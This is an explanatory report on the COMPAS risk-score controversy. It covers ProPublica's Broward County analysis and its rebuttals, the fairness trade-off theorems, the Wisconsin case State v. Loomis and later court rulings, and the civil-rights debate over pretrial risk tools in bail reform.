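# ProPublica's "Machine Bias" in courts and policy: the legal and political debate over criminal risk scores

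## What did ProPublica report about COMPAS, and how was it disputed?

Risk assessment tools in criminal justice use data on how similar people behaved to score how likely a person is to be rearrested or to miss court. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is one of the most widely used in the United States. Northpointe, now part of equivant, developed it and sold it to courts, jails and probation departments. In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from one Florida county. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe rejected the charge, and three criminologists wrote a rebuttal. Within months, researchers had proved that the two sides were relying on different measures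 of fairness, which an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy together. Civil rights groups later cited ProPublica's finding in the fight over bail reform, where much of the argument depends on which measure people use.

### How COMPAS works and where courts used it

Defendants answer some of the 137 questions in a COMPAS assessment, and staff fill in the rest from criminal records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* quotes questions about whether a parent ever went to jail or prison, how many friends take illegal drugs, and whether the person agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal". Race is not among the questions. The software turns the answers into raw scores on several scales, then converts each to a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference population. A score of 8 therefore reflects a person's rank in that population, not an 80% chance of rearrest. Scores from 1 to 4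 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

Most of the 137 items are not used in the risk scores. According to equivant's 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, they measure "needs", such as substance abuse or social isolation, which are meant to guide treatment. The scale for violent reoffending has only five inputs, which Severson's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) lists as history of violence, history of noncompliance, vocational and educational problems, current age, and age at first arrest. Northpointe has published which variables go into each scale but keeps the weights secret, so defendants cannot recompute their scores.

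By 2016, officials were using these scores at almost every stage of the criminal justice process. ProPublica counted nine states where judges received risk assessment results at sentencing. Broward County, Florida, had adopted COMPAS in 2008 as an alternative to building another jail. Its judges saw the scores when deciding whom to release before trial, but the county did not use them in sentencing. Wisconsin's corrections department attached COMPAS results to the presentence report, the background report a judge receives before sentencing, and kept using the tool through parole.

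One Wisconsin case gives unusually direct evidence that a score affected a sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and under a plea deal the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's scores, called them "about as bad as it could be", and sentenced him to two years in state prison. At a later hearing Tim Brennan, who had co-founded Northpointe and created the score, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS. Another Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, was by then challenging the use of his score before the state's Supreme Court, which soon afterwards allowed judges to keep considering the scores as long as written warnings came with them.

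Concern about risk scores predates ProPublica's report. Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, raised it in August 2014 in a speech to defence lawyers, *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the National Association of Criminal Defense* (2014). Holder approved of risk scores in parole and reentry programmes, but objected to sentencing people based on their education, socioeconomic background or neighbourhood, which he feared might "exacerbate unwarranted and unjust disparities". The Justice Department urged the US Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing guidelines, to study the question. The commission never launched a study, and ProPublica gave that as its reason for doing one. But ProPublica measured the errors in a score used mainly at bail, whereas Holder was worried about what goes into a score and about its use at sentencing.

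### The Broward County analysis

Florida's open-records laws let ProPublica obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the journalists kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 random cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The journalists defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, the period Northpointe's own guide gives for the score, and did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing court. They grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" because the guide says both draw the interest of supervision agencies.

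For 7,214 people they had what they took to be a full two-year record. The published counts for the Black and white defendants among them are these:

| | Labelled low risk | Labelled higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, rearrested | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, rearrested | 461 | 505 | 966 |

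ProPublica's headline finding was that COMPAS more often overstated the risk of Black defendants and understated the risk of white defendants. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 (45%) had a higher-risk label, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). This share is the false positive rate. The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people whom the tool had labelled low risk, which was 532 of 1,901 for Black defendants (28%) and 461 of 966 for white defendants (48%).

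In the "higher risk" column, by contrast, the rearrest rates were similar, at 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). A higher-risk label therefore meant roughly the same thing for both groups, and if anything it slightly understated the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

ProPublica also used a regression, a statistical model, to estimate the link between race and score while holding prior crimes, age, gender and later rearrest constant. Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score, and 77% more likely on the scale for violent crime. The violent-crime scale performed poorly for everyone, as only 20% of the people it flagged were later rearrested for a violent crime. The article's description of the general score as "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" is less fair, because it rests on the 61% of flagged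 people who were rearrested. Counting both low and higher labels, 65% were right. Calling everybody low risk would have been right 55% of the time, so the tool added some accuracy, but not much.

### The replies

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company's central claim was that COMPAS has predictive parity, meaning that defendants with the same risk label are rearrested equally often in each racial group. It also said that ProPublica had ignored the difference in underlying rearrest rates and had inflated the false positives by grouping medium scores with high ones.

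The second complaint does not hold up well. ProPublica had already repeated the count with only high scores treated as risky, and the gap widened in relative terms. Among defendants with no new arrest, 16% of Black defendants and 5% of white ones were labeled risky. ProPublica's answer to the first complaint was weaker. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* pointed to likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher-risk label raises the odds of rearrest. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white ones, so the label was more informative about white defendants. But ProPublica also concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the opposite, 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants, because Black defendants started from higher odds.

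The criminologists Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel wrote a sharper rebuttal, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reanalysed data on 5,278 of the same defendants using standards from educational and psychological testing, where a test counts as unbiased if a given score predicts the same outcome in every group. Rearrest rates for white and Black defendants were close at each risk level: 29% and 35% for those rated low, 53% and 56% for medium, and 73% and 75% for high. The score also ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. In a randomly chosen pair of one defendant who was rearrested and one who was not, the rearrested defendant had the higher score about 69% of the time among white defendants and 70% among Black defendants.

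Flores and colleagues' other criticisms vary in strength. They correctly pointed out that ProPublica treated an interaction between race and score as real even though it missed the usual threshold of statistical significance in a sample of over 10,000. They also objected that ProPublica tested the recidivism scales on pretrial defendants, when Northpointe had built them for people on probation. But Broward's judges were getting those scores at bail hearings, so this objection applies more to the county than to the journalists. Flores and colleagues argued that dividing people into two risk groups invalidated the false positive finding altogether, though any court that acts on a risk label does something similar. They declined to endorse using COMPAS at sentencing, but feared that a faulty charge of bias would stall reforms that could shrink the prison population.

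### Why both sets of figures can be right

Nobody in this exchange had the counts wrong in a way that would explain the disagreement. The explanation is arithmetical, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put it in one line:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that is rearrested. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled higher risk who are rearrested. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The tool correctly flags a share 1−FNR of rearrested people, and for each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of mistaken flags per rearrested person. Multiplying that by p/(1−p), the number of rearrested people for each person with no new arrest, gives the FPR, the share of people with no new arrest who are mistakenly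 flagged.

In Broward County p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which makes p/(1−p) about 1.06 and 0.65. Now imagine a tool that treats the groups identically in the other two respects, with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% for both. The last two factors multiply to 0.4 in each group, and the false positive rates come out at 42% and 26%. Most of the gap ProPublica found would appear even with this even-handed tool. (The actual gap was wider mainly because COMPAS caught a larger share of the Black defendants who were rearrested.)

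A risk score could instead have equal error rates for both groups. If, in each group, it wrongly labeled 32% of people with no new arrest as higher risk and 37% of rearrested people as low risk, about 68% of Black defendants labeled higher risk would be rearrested, compared with about 56% of white defendants. This would satisfy Northpointe's critics, but it would give a judge good reason to interpret the same label differently depending on the defendant's race.

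Moving the cut-off does not remove the imbalance, which Chouldechova found in COMPAS across the range of possible thresholds. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores without any cut-off. They considered three conditions: a score corresponds to the same real probability in each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and so do people who do not reoffend. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem covers any method of assigning risk, including a human judge's estimates, so abandoning the software would not avoid the trade-off. ProPublica covered this work in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. The standard view is now that both sides were right, and *Data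 Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still uses the same percentages to reach that conclusion.

Even when the figures are correct, which of them should matter depends on what a court does with the risk label. Chouldechova considers a rule under which people labelled high risk get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference in average penalty between the groups is then the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. With Broward's figures and a range of one to three years, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would get sentences about five months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended. If the label led to drug treatment instead of custody, the same gap in false positive rates would affect defendants quite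 differently.

### Rearrest, and later looks at the data

All of these figures count arrests, and nobody observed who actually committed a new crime. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and a score can have perfect predictive parity for arrests while overstating how often Black defendants offend. Flores and colleagues acknowledged that their outcome was limited to new arrests. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), which uses the Broward data to test whether such models measure anything beyond youth, also notes that valid proxies for offending are hard to find.

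Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, looked at when each defendant was scored and found an error in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year files. Among people scored too late for two years of follow-up, the journalists had dropped those with no new arrest but kept those who were rearrested. This inflates the rearrest rates, and therefore the 63% and 59% figures. It does not affect the 45% and 23% figures, because those are shares of the people with no new arrest.

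ProPublica's regression is easier to challenge than its error rates. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* partly reconstructed the COMPAS formula from public data and found that the score depends on age nonlinearly. After the researchers subtracted their estimate of the age effect, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race. ProPublica had controlled for age with three broad bands, which could easily miss a nonlinear effect. However, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applied three causal estimation methods to the COMPAS data and estimated the racial bias at between 12% and 19%. Such estimates are limited by the variables available to control for, and the Broward files contain criminal records and scores but not the defendants' questionnaire answers.

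### Where COMPAS is still in use

COMPAS remained in use after the controversy. Severson, writing in January 2026, says hundreds of jurisdictions use it for pretrial, sentencing and correctional decisions, but the sources cited for this claim are from 2009 and 2019. The firmest recent evidence comes from a study of one jail, the Metropolitan Detention Center in Bernalillo County, New Mexico. Staff there run COMPAS within 72 hours of admission on anyone still in custody, and use the result to set the person's security level and housing. The study covers 40,170 bookings between April 2021 and December 2024 and tests whether the classifications predicted misconduct inside the jail, which occurred in 14.4% of bookings. It does not examine sentencing or rearrest after release.

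## How did the Wisconsin Supreme Court rule on COMPAS in State v. Loomis, and what followed?

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, even though neither the judge nor the defendant can see how the software calculates it. The court limited how judges may use the scores and required written warnings about them. No justice dissented. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in the same case in May 2017, that it knew of no other state high court or federal appeals court that had faced the same due process questions.

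### The plea and the sentence

Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five crimes after a drive-by shooting in La Crosse in February 2013. They believed he had driven the car for the gunman. Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards, and he pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea deal, prosecutors dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", which meant the judge could consider them in sentencing, up to the maximum for the two crimes Loomis had admitted.

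The presentence report rated Loomis high risk on all three COMPAS risk scales, which cover the pretrial period, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. In the same report, the state's corrections department warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison, or for how long. The prosecutor nevertheless listed the high scores among the "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including on supervision) and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized".

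Loomis got four years for fleeing, two in prison and two under supervision after release. He got seven years for driving without consent, four in prison and three under supervision. Horne ordered him to serve the terms one after the other, for a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, the forensic psychologist David Thompson, testified in January 2015 that COMPAS was originally a tool to help corrections departments allocate resources, and that judges should not use it to decide on incarceration. Horne replied that without the score the sentence "would have been exactly the same". An appeals court then asked the Wisconsin Supreme Court to decide the case.

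### The three due process arguments

Loomis objected only to the use of COMPAS risk scores at sentencing. Wisconsin defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and therefore to check what is in the presentence report. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court had overturned a death sentence because the judge had used parts of such a report that the defence never saw. Loomis's lawyer argued in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2015) that COMPAS's secret weights put Loomis in much the same position, since he could see his score but not how the software had reached it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the judge, which listed 21 questions about his criminal history with the answers, including that he had 12 previous arrests. He could check those answers and use other evidence to argue that the score was wrong.

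His second argument was that COMPAS could not support an individual sentence because it describes groups. Thompson compared the tool to car insurance, where teenage boys pay more because of how other teenage boys drive. The corrections department acknowledged in its guidance that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even with no violent offence on record. The court accepted that letting the score decide the sentence would raise a due process problem, but thought that, as one factor among several, the score gave judges more complete information. It expected judges to depart from the score when it did not fit, as the department expects its staff to do in about 10% of cases.

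The third argument concerned gender. The court had held in 2010 that due process forbids sentencing someone on the basis of gender, but the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS uses it. Loomis said it counted as a risk factor in its own right, while the state said the software merely compares men with men and women with women. The U.S. Department of Justice later pointed out that comparing Loomis only with other men could have lowered his score, because men reoffend more often than women on average. The court did not resolve how COMPAS uses gender. It held that taking gender into account makes the scores more accurate for everyone, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on his gender.

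### The limits and the five cautions

Under the ruling, judges may consider a COMPAS score when they decide:

- whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison
- whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community
- what conditions to attach to probation or supervision, and how to respond to violations.

Under Loomis, Wisconsin judges may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and the score may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

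It is hard to see how a judge could keep these uses apart. Deciding that someone is too risky to supervise in the community often means sending that person to prison, as Horne did when he ruled out probation.

The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to list the limits on its use, along with five cautions:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
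- The scores come from group data, so they can pick out high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
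- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The fourth caution was already partly out of date. According to *COMPAS Wisconsin norming*, a January 2016 memo from the Wisconsin Department of Corrections, the department switched to Wisconsin norm groups, the reference populations behind the scores, on January 25, almost six months before the ruling. The main new group, made up of 76,776 Wisconsin assessments, replaced data from six other states. The change did not apply to older scores, so "national sample" was still accurate for Loomis, though not for anyone assessed after the switch.

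Norming changes the comparison group, whereas validation tests whether people with higher scores are rearrested more often. The memo says the new comparison groups increase validity but gives no rearrest figures, so it does not supply the validation the court found missing. The justices said the cautions should change as new evidence arrived.

### How ProPublica's report entered the case

Loomis's claim did not involve race. In a footnote to his December 2015 brief, Rosenberg wrote that possible racial discrimination and issues of class were "not before the Court in this appeal". The justices heard oral argument on April 5, 2016, seven weeks before ProPublica published *Machine Bias* on May 23, and issued their opinion on July 13.

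In the part of its opinion about accuracy, the court repeated ProPublica's finding that COMPAS's errors were unequal for Black and white defendants. It noted that Northpointe disputed the analysis, but said that "this study and others raise concerns" about how COMPAS's risk factors correlate with race. In a footnote, the court said it could not judge the reliability of the research it cited and was not endorsing any study. It also cited *Machine Bias*, along with a 2008 study, for the claim that COMPAS predicts reoffending better for white offenders than for Black ones. Flores and colleagues found almost no such difference in the Broward County data.

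The third caution is therefore the clearest trace of the reporting, though it also had other support. The court cited a 2015 law review article for the concern that risk tools may classify too many minority offenders as high risk. The state's own lawyers had mentioned an evaluation in which COMPAS was least predictive for African Americans (Schimel and Remington, 2016, *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent*). The justices might well have written a similar caution without ProPublica. Loomis had brought no equal protection claim, the usual constitutional route for challenging discrimination by the state, so the justices could not easily have gone further than a warning to judges, and they did not rule on whether COMPAS discriminates.

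### The two concurrences

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that the majority had sometimes written "rely" where it meant "consider". In her view, a judge may consider a COMPAS score by weighing it along with other factors, but relying on it for the sentence would violate due process.

Her distinction makes it matter a great deal how Horne used the score. The court found that he had given it "little or no weight", while Schimel and Remington had conceded that he "did rely on COMPAS at sentencing". They probably meant only that he had treated it as one relevant factor, which Roggensack would have allowed. Still, the main evidence that the score made no difference is Horne's statement almost 17 months after the sentencing, at a hearing on whether to undo the sentence. At sentencing, he had named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation.

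Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority opinion but would have required judges to discuss COMPAS's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. She cited Eric Holder's warning about risk scores at sentencing, and ProPublica's articles as studies that echoed it. She wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers at oral argument how COMPAS works, but "few answers were available". Northpointe had asked to file a brief explaining the tool, and the court refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get".

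### Can a defendant contest a secret score?

The majority's answer to the secrecy argument works for the inputs. If the COMPAS report had listed 12 arrests when Loomis had only five, he could have said so. But he could not find out how much the correction would change his score, whether the software had calculated it correctly, or whether the weights made sense.

Even Loomis's expert, Thompson, who had extensive training in COMPAS, seems to have had trouble identifying what goes into the risk scores. He testified that they use only three factors: age at first offence, current age and criminal history. Schimel and Remington said this was incorrect and listed others from Northpointe's published guide, including criminal associates and drug involvement. If a specialist can get the list of factors wrong, an ordinary defence lawyer has little chance of challenging their weights.

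The state gave a better reply than the court did, arguing that researchers can test a tool without its formula by following people over time and comparing their scores with what they do. ProPublica and its critics both tested COMPAS this way. The state also compared the score to a psychiatrist's testimony that a defendant is dangerous, which courts allow although nobody knows exactly how the psychiatrist weighed each fact. But a lawyer can cross-examine a psychiatrist. And a validation study shows how well a tool works on average, which does little to help someone who thinks his own score is wrong. In 2016 Wisconsin did not even have a completed validation study.

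### Do warnings change what judges do?

The court's best argument for allowing the scores was that judges would have less information without them. It said that decisions about treatment and supervision had often depended on a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's usual practice. The court had urged judges since 2004 to seek more complete information before sentencing.

The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis*, objects that the court put the quantity of information ahead of its quality. Telling judges that studies have "raised questions" about race, without naming the studies or saying how serious the problem is, does not tell them how far to discount a score, and most judges are poorly placed to work that out. The comment also warns of anchoring, people's tendency to shift their judgments towards a number they have seen, even when they know it is unreliable.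 It recommends stricter measures, such as excluding tools with secret methods. Loomis's own sentencing gives this critique some support, because Horne cited the scores even though the presentence report warned against using them to decide whether to imprison someone.

Virginia offers better evidence on how judges use risk scores. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, points out that Virginia's tool, unlike COMPAS, is public. Since July 2002 the state has used it statewide for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who would otherwise face jail or prison. The tool adds up points for factors such as age, gender, employment and criminal record. If the total is below a cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommends an alternative punishment, which the judge may refuse.

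Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the risk-score cut-off for recommending diversion with those just above it. The two groups should be very similar apart from the recommendation, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off is probably due to the tool. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

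Stevenson and Doleac measured the tool's effect by comparing eligible and ineligible offenders before and after its introduction. Incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change overall, because heavier sentences for people with high scores offset lighter ones for people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been about 15 points.

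The study found no evidence that the racial gap in sentences widened statewide, though its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. The gap did widen in the courts where the scores had the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. An analysis of the scores alone, like ProPublica's, would miss this difference in leniency.

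In the version published five years later, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety or drop in incarceration. In their simulations, strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

The evidence from Virginia doesn't directly test Wisconsin's warnings, because Virginia's judges saw a recommendation and not a list of cautions. But it does make it harder to assume that a score merely confirms what a judge already thinks. Judges also differ a good deal in their attitudes to risk assessment. One judge surveyed for *Judging Risk*, a *California Law Review* article, reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics," but most thought that sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account.

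### The US Supreme Court and later rulings

Loomis asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take his case in October 2016, and in March 2017 the court invited the federal government to give its views. The U.S. Department of Justice advised against review. It agreed that risk scores at sentencing raise "novel constitutional questions", but thought this was the wrong case to settle them. The Wisconsin court had approved only narrow uses, it was still unclear how COMPAS handled gender, and Loomis had conceded that racial bias was not at issue. The department also argued that any error was probably harmless, because Judge Horne had said the sentence would have been the same without the score. It added that courts had hardly begun to consider the subject. Indiana's was the only other state high court to have addressed a similar question, and in 2010 it had also allowed the scores as a supplement to other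 evidence.

The brief raised more concerns about secrecy than its conclusion suggests. It accepted that a secret method might contain a scoring error or statistical flaw that a defendant could not effectively counter. It said a secret score might violate due process if the defendant could not see the facts behind it, or if it helped set a "presumptive" prison term. It also noted that Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had avoided the problem by using public tools. Wisconsin law kept Loomis's COMPAS report sealed, so the government's lawyers had not seen it.

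On June 26, 2017, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case. That was not a ruling on the merits, so *Loomis* remained binding only in Wisconsin.

Iowa's highest court could have taken up the question the following year, in three cases about a different tool, the Iowa Risk Revised, but it did not rule on due process. The state's court of appeals had sided with at least two of the defendants. It had reversed Gordon's sentence, and in Guise's case it had found that no legislation supported using the tool at sentencing, according to Justia's *Iowa Supreme Court Decisions 2018* (2018). The high court vacated both decisions on December 14, 2018. In *State v. Guise*, the Iowa Supreme Court (2018) cited that day's decision in *State v. Gordon*, which held that a defendant could not raise the due process argument for the first time on appeal. The American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme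 Court Rules (or Doesn't) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018) reports the same outcome in the third case, *State v. Buesing*.

Iowa's courts were still hearing challenges to risk scores in March 2025. Ryan Allen complained that his assessment counted him as unemployed before prison, although he now had a job in prison. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2025) upheld his sentence, holding that the sentencing judge had properly considered the assessment.

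## Why did civil rights groups oppose risk tools in bail reform, and what did states do?

In the mid-2010s many American reformers hoped that risk assessment tools would let courts give up money bail, which keeps people in jail before trial because they are too poor to pay. By 2020 more than 100 civil rights and community groups opposed the tools, and so did one of the tools' former leading promoters. ProPublica's finding was part of the reason, but the groups also argued more broadly that courts should release most people awaiting trial without scoring them. Among the states, New Jersey adopted a tool and cut its pretrial jail population by 44%, Californians voted down a law that would have replaced money bail with risk scores, and Illinois abolished money bail and made the tools optional.

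### Why reformers wanted scores

Each county court in California sets a list of bail amounts. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 25* (2020), Los Angeles County set bail at $20,000 for forgery and $250,000 for arson of a home. People who cannot pay the full amount can pay a bail agent a nonrefundable fee, typically up to 10% of the bail, and those who cannot afford the fee generally stay in jail. Kenneth Humphrey, accused of stealing $5 and a bottle of cologne, was in jail for nearly a year.

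Courts that stop using money bail need another way to decide whom to release. One option is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation launched in 2013. It uses nine factors based on age, the current charge, criminal record and missed court dates, and needs no interview. It produces separate scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, plus a flag for the risk of violence. Unlike Northpointe, the foundation publishes the weights. By mid-2018 the PSA was in use in 18 states, according to a *Government Technology* article republished by the Rosenberg Foundation.

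On May 10, 2017, five organisations of public defenders and defence lawyers endorsed pretrial risk tools. The National Association for Public Defense's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* called them a "necessary component" of a fair pretrial system. It noted that courts set higher money bail for Black defendants and release them without payment less often. The signers treated the charge of racial bias as a reason to monitor the tools. Their main evidence against the charge came from Kentucky, where Black and white defendants with the same PSA risk level had almost identical failure rates. Northpointe had defended COMPAS on the same grounds, known as predictive parity, which does not rule out unequal false positive rates.

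### From endorsement to opposition

Human Rights Watch (2017) opposed the tools that July in a letter to two other reform groups. It conceded that judges are often biased too, but did not think this justified replacing their bias with an algorithm's. It also described a feedback loop in which pretrial detention makes a conviction more likely, and the conviction raises the person's score at the next arrest. It argued that using a tool does not guarantee that anyone will be released, because whoever controls the cut-offs can move them. Officials in New Jersey were already adjusting theirs under political pressure. Human Rights Watch wanted the law to rule out pretrial detention for most charges and require a detailed hearing for anyone who could still be detained.

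A much larger group took up the argument on July 30, 2018. In *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and more than 100 other organisations, including the ACLU and the NAACP, called for an end to money bail and the release of most accused people without risk tools. Since many courts already had them, the statement also set out six principles for places that used them anyway:

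- The tool must reduce racial disparities, and eventually eliminate them.
- It must never recommend detention. If it does not recommend release, the person gets a hearing.
- Courts may impose detention or supervision only after an individual hearing, at which the prosecution must prove a specific risk.
- The public can see the tool's factors, weights and thresholds, and defence lawyers can challenge a client's score.
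- The tool reports the chance of success, such as an 80% likelihood of attending every court date, and not the chance of failure.
- Local people and independent data scientists help design and oversee it, with power to pause its use in concert with elected officials.

The 2018 statement lists "error rate balance" and predictive parity as competing measures of fairness and calls on designers to give far more weight to avoiding false positives than false negatives, but it names neither ProPublica nor COMPAS. A later brief, *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Robinson and Koepke, 2019), gives firmer evidence of ProPublica's influence. Robinson and Koepke, who had helped develop the statement at the research group Upturn, explained the opposition for courts and officials. They cite *Machine Bias* as one reason distrust of the tools had become especially pressing, but they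 consider biased arrest data a deeper problem, which equal error rates would not solve.

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018) replied the next day. It agreed about transparency, community input and independent validation, but objected to the suggestion that the tools decide who stays in jail. It said the PSA gives judges information that they can consider or ignore. This is true, but it weakens the case for the tools, because a score that judges ignore cannot reduce detention. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment Is Biased And Indefensible*, Jeffrey Clayton (2020), director of the bail industry's American Bail Coalition, similarly argued that supporters could not promise science in place of judicial discretion and then defend the tools by appealing to that discretion.

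By March 2019, defence lawyers' groups no longer called risk tools necessary everywhere. The revised *Joint Statement* (2019) from ACCD, Gideon's Promise, NAPD, NACDL and NLADA supported the tools only where local defence lawyers and affected communities expected them to reduce unnecessary detention and racial bias, and said courts must not use them to justify detention. That July, 27 researchers signed a statement opposing the tools, which they argued do not accurately measure the risks judges must consider by law (Berkman Klein Center, *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, 2019).

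The sharpest reversal came from the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had spent years encouraging courts to adopt the tools. In its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (February 7, 2020), the institute said the tools could no longer be part of its solution because their data reflect structural racism and using those data deepens it. It also dropped them because many places that followed its advice had not released many more people, and racial disparities persisted even in those that had. The institute admitted that it had heard the objections about three years earlier and had not really listened. The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support for Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* reports that Ohio's Supreme Court had dropped a proposal to provide the tools to every judge in the state a few weeks before the institute's announcement.

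Others defended the tools. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin expanded an open letter to the institute into *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2022), a review of the evidence on accuracy, racial bias and detention. They concluded that the tools can help both people of colour and white people if courts use the results. *Pretrial Assessments* (2024), from NAPSA, the association of pretrial services agencies, says most studies found no bias or disparities in the tools. Whether a study finds bias depends largely on how it defines bias, as in the COMPAS dispute.

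### Worse than judges, or worse than release?

Defenders and critics of the tools were often comparing them with different alternatives. The defenders who endorsed them in 2017 were thinking of judges setting money bail, while Robinson and Koepke were thinking of a system in which simple rules release most people automatically and a prosecutor who wants to detain someone must prove the case at a hearing. A tool could easily improve on money bail and still keep more people in jail than a system of automatic release and hearings.

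Several of the objections apply even to a tool that is fairer than a judge. Judges must consider whether someone will flee or hurt somebody, whereas the tools mostly predict missed court dates and arrests of any kind. People often miss court because of a late bus, a lack of childcare or a misunderstanding about the date. Robinson and Koepke cite studies in which reminders reduced missed appearances by as much as a third. A score based on people who got no reminders will overstate the risk for people who get them.

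The tools' labels also overstate risk. Robinson and Koepke report that about 74% of people in the PSA's highest risk group avoid rearrest before trial, as do about 58% of those in COMPAS's. The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund gave a local example in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. New York City's tool had rated 88% of the fund's clients as moderate or high risk and not recommended them for release, yet 95% made all their court dates. This suggests that a "high risk" rating was a poor reason to jail them, though it doesn't show that the tool ranked people badly, since the fund had paid these clients' bail.

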